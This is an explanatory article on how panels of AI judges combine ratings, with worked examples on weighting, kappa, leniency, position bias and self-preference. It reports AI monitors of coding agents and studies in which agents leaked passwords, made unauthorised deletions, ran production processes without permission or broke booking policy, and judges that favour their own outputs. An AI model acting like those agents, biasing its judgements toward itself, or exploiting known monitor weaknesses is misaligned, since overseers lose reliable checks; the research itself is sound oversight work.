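# Combining the ratings of AI judges that evaluate one another, and when the most reliable judge prevails

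## What are AI judges that rate one another, and what should the combined rating achieve?

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, or its own. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, supply training signals and check how a new model behaves. Because a single judge makes mistakes, researchers often give the same item to a panel of several judges and combine their ratings into one verdict. In some panels the judges also evaluate one another, and those evaluations determine how much each judge's rating counts.

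Ideally, such a panel would find its most reliable judge and follow it. A reliable judge gives ratings close to the ground truth, which is the correct rating of an item, known to someone outside the panel. A judge can be consistent or agree with the others without being reliable. Whether the panel follows its best judge depends on where the judges' trust in one another comes from and on what each judge does when the others disagree with it. The mathematics is much older than language models, since statisticians have long had to combine readings from instruments of unequal quality.

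### Using a language model as a judge

Human raters are the reference standard for judging machine-written text, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text, are cheap and repeatable but work poorly for questions that have many good answers. Large language models (LLMs) can follow written grading instructions and apply them to any number of answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives (such as a rubric or a model answer) and ŷ is the verdict. In this basic form, the judge has only x and C, so it cannot run the code it is grading or look up a citation.

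*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of using language models as judges, and it describes the usual methods. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either method can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Comparing every pair requires many judgments as the number of answers grows, since ten answers make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading requires only one judgment per answer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

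Single scores also produce ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines judges that must pick the best of several answers. One judge used only about 20 distinct scores. It gave two answers the same score 67% of the time, and more than one answer tied for the top score in 99% of cases. In a test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always preferred one answer when asked to compare two directly, which recovered differences that its separate scores had hidden. The paper also cites a caution from earlier work that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) considers comparisons suited to collecting preferences for training, and single scores suited to tasks where the size of the number matters, such as grading against a rubric. Most of the theory of combining opinions also uses single numbers, because they can be averaged.

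### Why human oversight leans on AI judges

People struggle to supervise an AI agent that works faster than they can review or outside their expertise (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI's former Superalignment team made a stronger claim, quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*: "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions from earlier work. One concerns making good use of limited human oversight in training, and the other concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

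One elaborate proposal in this field is debate, in which AI agents argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which learned evaluators supervise other learned evaluators in a hierarchy with human judgement at the top. The evidence for debate is still mostly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

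Simpler systems, in which one model checks another, are already in use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews the completed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and passes suspicious cases to people. Anthropic relied on an automated audit when it reported that its Mythos 5.1 model was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes an investigator model that puts the target model through simulated scenarios and a separate judge model that scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Each target goes through 2,300 sessions.

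### When the judges are also among the judged

In mutual evaluation, unlike in those examples, each model is both judge and judged. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, which were presented in random order and without names. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement to measure how well models fit a written set of values, such as kindness. Two models respond to a scenario, and a judge from the same group compares the responses against those values without knowing which models wrote them. The responding models are not shown the criteria.

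Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, therefore affects the result directly. Gao and colleagues found systematic self-preference even when the answers were anonymous, although combining the rankings of all six models reduced its effect.

Ratings of answers can also serve as ratings of judges. If the panel rates a model's answers highly, it can give that model more weight as a judge. Chang and colleagues build on the premise that a model which fits the values better is also better at recognising them in others, but they concede that this may not hold for some traits. They suggest that kind models are probably good judges of kindness, but that a plainspoken model may not be especially good at recognising plain speech. The same doubt applies to correctness, since solving a problem and finding the mistake in someone else's solution are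 different skills.

### Rating items, rating judges and revising

Panels of this kind perform three tasks that are easy to confuse. Rating an item means scoring an answer, and one can check the score against the ground truth if anyone has it. Rating a judge means deciding how much weight its scores deserve, based on its record over many items. A single impressive verdict counts for little. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested how well language models could identify the most reliable of four peers from a history of earlier interactions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the frontier models stayed above 85%, while small models fell to between 40% and 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

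A judge revises when it changes its own rating after seeing the ratings or reasons of others. A panel can combine ratings without any revision. You et al. contrast Multi-Agent Verification, which gives each verifier a different aspect to check and adds up their approvals without discussion, with debate systems that show each judge its peers' reasons. In CollabEval, where judges deliberate, the discussion can stop when they agree or when another round leaves the results unchanged. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another, so a model might correctly identify its most reliable peer and still keep its own rating. Theorists of opinion call this tendency to keep one's own rating stubbornness.

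### A panel of three judges

A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. An item has a true quality of 6, and judges A, B and C rate it 6, 7 and 9. For a judge that does not lean high or low, the error variance in the table is the average squared difference between its rating and the truth over many items. A is therefore typically off by about 1 point, B by about 2 and C by about 3. The last three columns form the trust matrix.

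| Judge | Rating | Error variance | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each row belongs to the judge that gives the trust, and each column to the judge that receives it. Each row sums to 1, so its entries can serve as weights in an average. If A uses its row to revise its rating of 6, given B's rating of 7 and C's of 9, its new rating is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.6. The same calculation moves B to 6.7 and C to 8.0. B gives A more trust than it gives itself, while C, the least reliable judge, gives itself 0.6.

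A trust matrix may not assign more trust to more reliable judges, because that depends on how its entries were set. In *EigenBench*, for instance, an entry is the estimated probability that one model, as judge, would pick another model's response as the best of the whole group. This measures approval of the other model's answers and is used as a proxy for confidence in that model's judgement.

Trust also differs from influence, which is the share of the final combined rating that comes from one judge's starting rating. C gives only 0.2 of its trust directly to A, but it also gives 0.2 to B, which gives half of its trust to A. Once judges revise more than once, A's starting rating also affects C's rating through B.

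### Bias, random error and shared error

How much a panel gains from averaging depends on the kind of mistakes its judges make.

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when a judge scores every long answer two points too high. Random error varies without a pattern, as when a judge gives the same answer 5 on one run and 7 on the next. A shared error is a mistake that several judges make on the same item, as when A, B and C all accept the same invented citation.

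Averaging works well against random error when the judges err independently, because one judge's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. If three such judges each have an error variance of 3, the mean of their ratings has an error variance of 1. But a judge's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and if every judge on the panel has the same bias, averaging does not reduce that bias.

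Common biases are one source of shared errors, and common origins may be another. Transformer warns that if today's models help to build the next ones, they will pass on their blind spots. A panel of models related in this way could agree closely on a wrong rating.

### What "converging on the most reliable judge" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different outcomes, and a panel can reach one without another.

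- **Full weight:** A has an influence of 1, and B and C have none.
- **Same view:** the judges reach consensus, the state in which all of them hold the same rating, and that rating is the one A started with.
- **Equal accuracy:** over many items, the combined rating has an expected squared error no larger than A's own.

If the judges reach consensus, giving A full weight ensures that the other two conditions also hold, but the reverse is not true. Had C given the item 5 instead of 9, the plain mean of 6, 7 and 5 would have been 6, the same as A's rating, even though A would have had only a third of the influence. That match would be luck and would probably not recur on the next item. With the actual ratings, B and C are both too high, so a weighted average can equal 6 only if A receives all the weight.

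Full weight sounds like the natural goal, but it wastes information. Suppose that the three judges have no bias and that their errors are independent. If the weights w sum to 1, the error variance of the combined rating is

w_A² × 1 + w_B² × 4 + w_C² × 9.

With all the weight on A, the variance is 1. If a share s of the weight moves from A to B, the variance becomes (1 − s)² + 4s², or 1 − 2s + 5s². For small s, 2s is larger than 5s², so including B's rating lowers the variance even though B is much less reliable than A. For this pair, the variance is lowest, at 0.8, when s is 0.2. When s is above 0.4, the variance is higher than with A alone.

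For all three judges, the weights are best when shifting weight between any two of them can't lower the variance. This happens when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the judge's error variance, which statisticians call inverse-variance weighting. The reciprocals here are 1, 0.25 and 0.11, which sum to 1.36. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, and the combined rating has an error variance of 1/1.36, or 0.73.

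| Weights on A, B and C | Rating of this item | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (1, 0, 0) | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain mean (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 7.33 | 1.56 |
| Inverse variance (0.73, 0.18, 0.08) | 6.43 | 0.73 |
| A's trust row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 6.60 | 0.81 |
| B's trust row (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 6.70 | 0.98 |
| C's trust row (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 8.00 | 3.44 |

On this one item, A alone is exactly right and the inverse-variance rating misses by 0.43. But A is not exact on every item, and the panel's ratings alone don't show when it is. Over many items the inverse-variance rating is closer to the truth than A's, so giving A all the weight is too low a goal. A more sensible minimum is that the combined rating be at least as accurate as A's. The plain mean fails to meet it, because C's large errors add more error than the extra opinions remove. The weights in A's trust row meet it comfortably,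 and those in B's barely do.

The calculation requires the error variances, which one cannot compute directly without ground truth for at least a sample of items. It also requires the judges' errors to be independent. If we combine only A and B, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, B's rating adds nothing to A's, and the best weights are 1 for A and 0 for B.

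## How reliable is a single AI judge?

The example gave the error variances of judges A, B and C. Measuring them for real judges requires correct ratings to compare against, which are expensive, so developers often check something easier, such as whether a judge gives the same verdict twice or agrees with another model. A judge can pass both checks and still be wrong much of the time.

### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

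Consistency is how often a judge repeats its own verdict on the same item. Agreement is how often its verdict matches another judge's. Accuracy is how often it matches the ground truth or, more commonly, human labels that stand in for it. The word "reliability" can mislead, because statisticians often use it to mean consistency alone and use "validity" to mean that an instrument measures what it should. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) distinguishes the two as a judge's intrinsic consistency and its alignment with humans.

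Suppose we run A, B and C ten times on the item from the example and get 6, 7 and 9 every time. All three are perfectly consistent, but C is always three points too high. Averaging C's runs does not help, because it reduces only the error that changes from one run to the next. If C's error variance were 9, with 8 from error that stays the same on every run and 1 from error that varies, averaging ten runs would reduce the total only to 8.1.

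A judge's measured consistency depends heavily on its settings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports low agreement between runs of the same judge with the same prompt, on tasks that included scoring summaries and ranking conversations. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much more stable verdicts. They ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The 17 judges they tested for consistency averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. A score of 1 would mean that the judges always repeated their verdicts. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

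An AI judge can be highly consistent but very inaccurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. A judge read each transcript and passed or failed the agent. When it judged the same transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of cases. In one disagreement, the agent cancelled a booking against the airline's policy. The benchmark failed the agent, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

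Agreement between judges is also often low. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same answers to finance tasks. The overall scores were 66.5 from Gemini 3 Flash, 61.9 from GPT-5.2 and 55.2 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the questions that required looking up financial data, Gemini gave 78.2 and Claude 49.4. When GPT-5.2 judged all twelve models in the study, the best and worst were about 20 points apart, so changing the judge can move one model's score by more than half that gap. Either at least one judge was far off on the look-up questions or the judges interpreted the grading instructions differently, but the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

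### Correcting for chance

Even a judge's agreement with ground truth can mislead, because two raters will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic introduced in 1960, corrects for this. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that marks all 100 correct agrees with the ground truth 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
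| Answer is correct | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Answer is incorrect | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 77 + 5 = 82 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.82. But it passes 92% of everything. If it handed out those passes at random, it would pass a correct answer 0.92 × 0.80 = 73.6% of the time and fail an incorrect one 0.08 × 0.20 = 1.6% of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.752. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the judge actually achieves:

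κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) = 0.27.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This judge is right 82% of the time, which is only modestly better than guessing.

Norman and colleagues found a large gap between percentage agreement and kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human preference 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The gap ranged from 34 to 41 points across the 21 judges. The paper attributes it to chance agreement, but chance probably explains only part of it. If judges matched people by luck one time in three, which is the paper's own figure for MT-Bench, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Some of the gap may come from how judges handle ties, because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa seems to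 include them.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer in fields such as mathematics and coding, the range was 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge may therefore deserve most of the weight on matters of taste but very little on mathematics, so a table that gives each judge a single error variance, like the one for A, B and C, is a simplification.

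### How accuracy hides leniency

When 95% of the items are good, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the bad items, and catching those is usually the reason for having a judge.

Real judges come close to this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback, including comments about errors that did not exist, less than 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

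The next table applies these rates to two collections of answers. The second row uses exactly 96% and 25%.

| Judge | Good items passed | Bad items caught | Accuracy when 95% are good | Kappa when 95% are good | Kappa when 50% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.17 | 0.37 |

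Accuracy ranks the useless judge first. Kappa correctly gives it a zero, but kappa's ranking of the other two depends on how many items are bad. Gemini's false alarms outweigh its extra catches in the mostly good collection, but it is clearly the better judge in the balanced one. Reporting the two rates separately is safer, because they show what kind of mistake a judge makes and let a reader work out the consequences for any mix of items.

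Leniency also shrinks the measured differences between the models under evaluation. Suppose one model gives valid feedback 90% of the time and another 70%. The lenient judge, which passes 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, would pass 93.9% of the first model's output and 89.7% of the second's, reducing a 20-point gap to about 4. Someone who knows the judge's two pass rates can reverse the calculation, but measuring those rates requires human labels. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. AICET found that a majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error in the estimate of a model's quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%, as one would expect when most of the judges err in the same direction.

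### Position and length

Judges can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Besides self-preference, the best-known biases are towards whichever answer comes first (or second) and towards the longer answer.

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same two answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time. The bias is the distance from that half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position in about 69% of its comparisons. The newer GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083.

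Qwen was also the most consistent judge in the study, with a score of 0.992. A judge that always leans towards the same position will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly when it sees the same pair in the same order, so its consistency is partly a product of the bias. For this reason, *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns that a statistical reliability analysis does not detect position bias. Swapping the order of the answers does reveal it. Averaged over the 17 judges in the consistency tests, the swap changed the verdict on 10% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench items and 38% of JudgeBench items, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4% and 2%.

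A developer can run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and accept a verdict only when both runs agree. This doubles the computation and leaves a pair undecided when the runs disagree, but that is better than a verdict that depends on the order of the answers.

Answer length now seems to influence judges much less, at least in direct comparisons. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's choice for all 21 models. Studies from around 2023 had found far larger effects. The new result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring length, and Norman and colleagues caution against assuming that the problem has gone away elsewhere.

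### When the judge can see what others said

A judge's rating can change with the position and length of the answers it compares. In panels where models talk to one another, a judge may also see the conversation around an answer, and that can change its rating even if no other model argues with the judge.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, isolated this effect. A model answered a factual question, read replies from simulated peers, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the peers' replies above it. Both ratings were of the same text, so any difference between them came from the added replies. The study used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four of the judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers on one of the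 benchmarks.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the judges' ratings shifted in opposite directions. Mistral-7B was more generous when all the peers were right and harsher when all of them were wrong. In the paper's statistical model, correct peers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9, and wrong peers divided the odds by the same amount. Gemma-2-9B did the reverse, and correct peers multiplied its odds by about 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted the same way as Gemma. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear shift on TruthfulQA but followed Mistral's pattern on the other two benchmarks, so the direction of a judge's shift can vary by benchmark. Removing all ratings of answers from a judge's own model family did not reverse any of these effects.

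The experiment cannot establish whether Mistral's pattern reflects conformity or Gemma's reflects contrariness, because the statistical model does not account for whether the answer agreed with the peers. A judge might mark down a mediocre answer only because better ones appear beside it. Whatever the mechanism, showing judges the surrounding discussion introduces a new source of error, which averaging over the panel could hide when the shifts cancel out. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge first rate the answer alone, then look at the discussion and report any change in its rating.

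The judges had trouble even without the peers. The four open models agreed only weakly when rating the same answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters and ordered scores) of 0.235. They gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. With the correct answer in the prompt, that rose to 97.5%, and the average gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers grew from 1.6 points to 3.3. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing the answer rather than in using the scale. These are small models, and a larger one would presumably know more of the answers.

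### Do stronger models judge better?

More capable models are generally more reliable judges on questions with a correct answer. Norman and colleagues found that kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, the same three models barely differed, scoring 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. The researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that use it, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do.

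Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found a similar trend among 16 judges. The researchers took real coding sessions, inserted failures such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions, and asked each judge to score the severity from 1 to 10 in 2,904 sessions. Newer and larger models came closer to the reference scores on average and varied less when rescoring the same session. Accuracy and consistency tended to rise together, with exceptions such as Qwen. Extended reasoning helped the small judges but made little difference to the largest.

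The reference scores came from a more elaborate pipeline of language models that were told which failure had been inserted. Apollo checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99, but acknowledges that the set-up is circular. A judge that tends to make the same errors as the pipeline will seem more accurate than it is.

Strong models also differed in severity. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production process without permission. The reference score was 8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5 because the damage was recoverable, while GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2; Opus 4.8 gave it a 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. A judge can rank sessions well and still be consistently too harsh or too mild, so Apollo measures the ranking and the size of the errors separately.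 Only the ranking matters for choosing the 50 worst sessions to review, but if every score above 7 triggers an alert, a mild judge will miss cases that a severe one would catch.

A stricter judge, however, is not necessarily better at telling good work from bad. Human annotators in Im's study confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The ordinary judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version of the test, and giving it the policy document did not help. The strongest model passed 6 without the policy document and caught all 11 with it, but with the document it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had behaved correctly. A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred also caught all 11, but it had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether to expect a change. Eleven cases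 are too few to rank the judges with confidence, but the strongest model's shift from passing most violations to failing most correct work is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Singapore study found no reliable link between judging ability and Elo, a rating that models earn when their answers win head-to-head comparisons. The models in that study are now more than a generation old, but the result is still relevant to panels that give models that answer well more weight as judges.

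False alarms are especially harmful when a judge checks many criteria at once. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol to check each spreadsheet against up to 109 criteria, such as whether the row labels are clear. If such a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each satisfied criterion, independently of the others, a perfect spreadsheet would get through 100 checks without a false alarm only 37% of the time. The benchmark therefore lets a spreadsheet pass with a small number of flagged violations. This protects good spreadsheets from the judge's mistakes, but it also lets some with real faults pass.

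## How far do AI judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

In mutual evaluation, every judge eventually scores its own work. A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write better answers than the other models. Much of the bias that early studies reported disappears once researchers separate these two explanations, but some judges still show a large bias.

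### Separating preference from quality

A judge shows self-preference when it picks its own answers more often than their quality warrants. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Independent raters, who don't know which model wrote which answer, pick the judge's answer 60 times. The judge's self-preference is then 10 percentage points.

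The net figure combines two kinds of error. Say the judge picks its own answer on 52 of the 60 questions where that answer is better, and on 18 of the 40 where it is worse. It has awarded itself 18 undeserved wins and missed 8 deserved ones. As a formula,

excess = (1 − q) × u − q × m,

where q is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and m is how often it rejects its own answer when it is better. Here that is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.10.

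A judge that picks its own answer over a better one doesn't necessarily favour itself. If it chose by flipping a coin, it would pick its own answer half the time, so if its answers were better on only 30% of the questions, it would pick them 20 percentage points too often without favouring them. Real judges can come close to guessing on hard questions, where a model that could not produce a good answer may also be unable to recognise one.

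*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied models that judged summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. This suggested that judges recognise their own writing and reward it, an idea that shaped much of the later research.

### Comparing one bad answer with another

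In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested such findings against a stricter baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. For questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they measured how likely the judge was to pick it over a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and measured again. The second comparison is about as hard as the first, but the judge has no answer of its own to favour. In the example above, the judge picks its own worse answer 45% of the time. If it picked other models' worse answers 40% of the time, only 5 points would count as self-preference.

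The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent bias also appeared when the judge evaluated other models' bad answers, which left 10.4%. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answers. The table gives some of the results.

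| Judge | Task | Picks own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
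| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 points |

The last two rows show results from a repeat of the summarisation experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. Here the preference reverses, with both judges more likely to pick an inferior summary if another model wrote it than if they wrote it themselves. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, with only a small human check, so this reversal is less certain than the mathematics results, where answers are plainly right or wrong.

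The 10.4% average can mislead because it offsets judges that favour themselves against judges that do the opposite. On MATH-500, the measured bias fell by an average of 98.8%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points. Larger models generally kept more of the bias than smaller ones. They also make fewer mistakes, so their figures rest on few questions, with 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 and 58 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU.

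The control also changes which judges look worst. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower rates of picking its own bad answers but the largest excess over the baseline.

Two answers can both lose to the reference without being equally bad, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and again using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

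### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to offer the judge two equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), with 20 models and 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, shown in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

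A judge whose choice often changes with the order of the answers will rarely make a choice that counts. To allow for this, the researchers also gave each judge pairs of equal answers by two other models, named one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge chose the target both times. The bias is the rate at which a judge chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, for a bias of about +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2% of the time, for a bias of −23 points.

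Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The 20 results average less than +2 points, so the average alone would show almost no self-preference, even though most of the judges were biased.

A judge can have a bias near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero, but only because it hardly ever picked the same answer again when the order of the two answers was swapped. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer 51% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a more convincing example of a fair judge, with a bias of +2 points and 82% correct on the same kind of test.

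Two features of the method weaken the results. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't. Human experts, who grouped answers by quality, agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also does not fully remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Because the target is arbitrary, a judge that favours bullet points will pick it about as often as a judge that dislikes them. If the judge that favours bullet points also writes in them, its preference will count as self-preference. This is as unfair to competing models as it would be if the judge recognised its own work.

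Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four judges that strongly favoured themselves. They asked each judge which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than overall, and took the majority of the five choices. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but the drop was 69.9% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes made it slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but increased it in Qwen models.

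### Changing only the authorship label

The judges in both experiments were not told who had written the answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a judge is told, truthfully or not, that an answer is its own.

They first removed writing style as a factor. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten models then rated the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Since no model wrote anything, a judge could not recognise its own phrasing. The models' selections were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection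 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Adjusting statistically for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge reduced the average self-preference to 0.18 points. The remaining preference came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, and the estimate without them was 0.003. These two judges gave at least 81% of their ratings on every quality to two adjacent scores.

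Removing two judges after seeing their scores is debatable. A second analysis kept all ten and let each have its own level of self-preference. It also found no significant average effect, but the judges differed considerably, as they did in the April study.

For the labelled test, the researchers paired one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally. They showed the judge each selection separately, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The selection's actual source had no significant effect on the rating.

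All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, with gaps from about 0.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges rated selections labelled as their own higher and the others lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings of selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of the others.

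A follow-up test used 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall rating by 0.20 points and its novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12. This may be because the models associate their own ideas with boldness rather than practicality, although the experiment doesn't test this.

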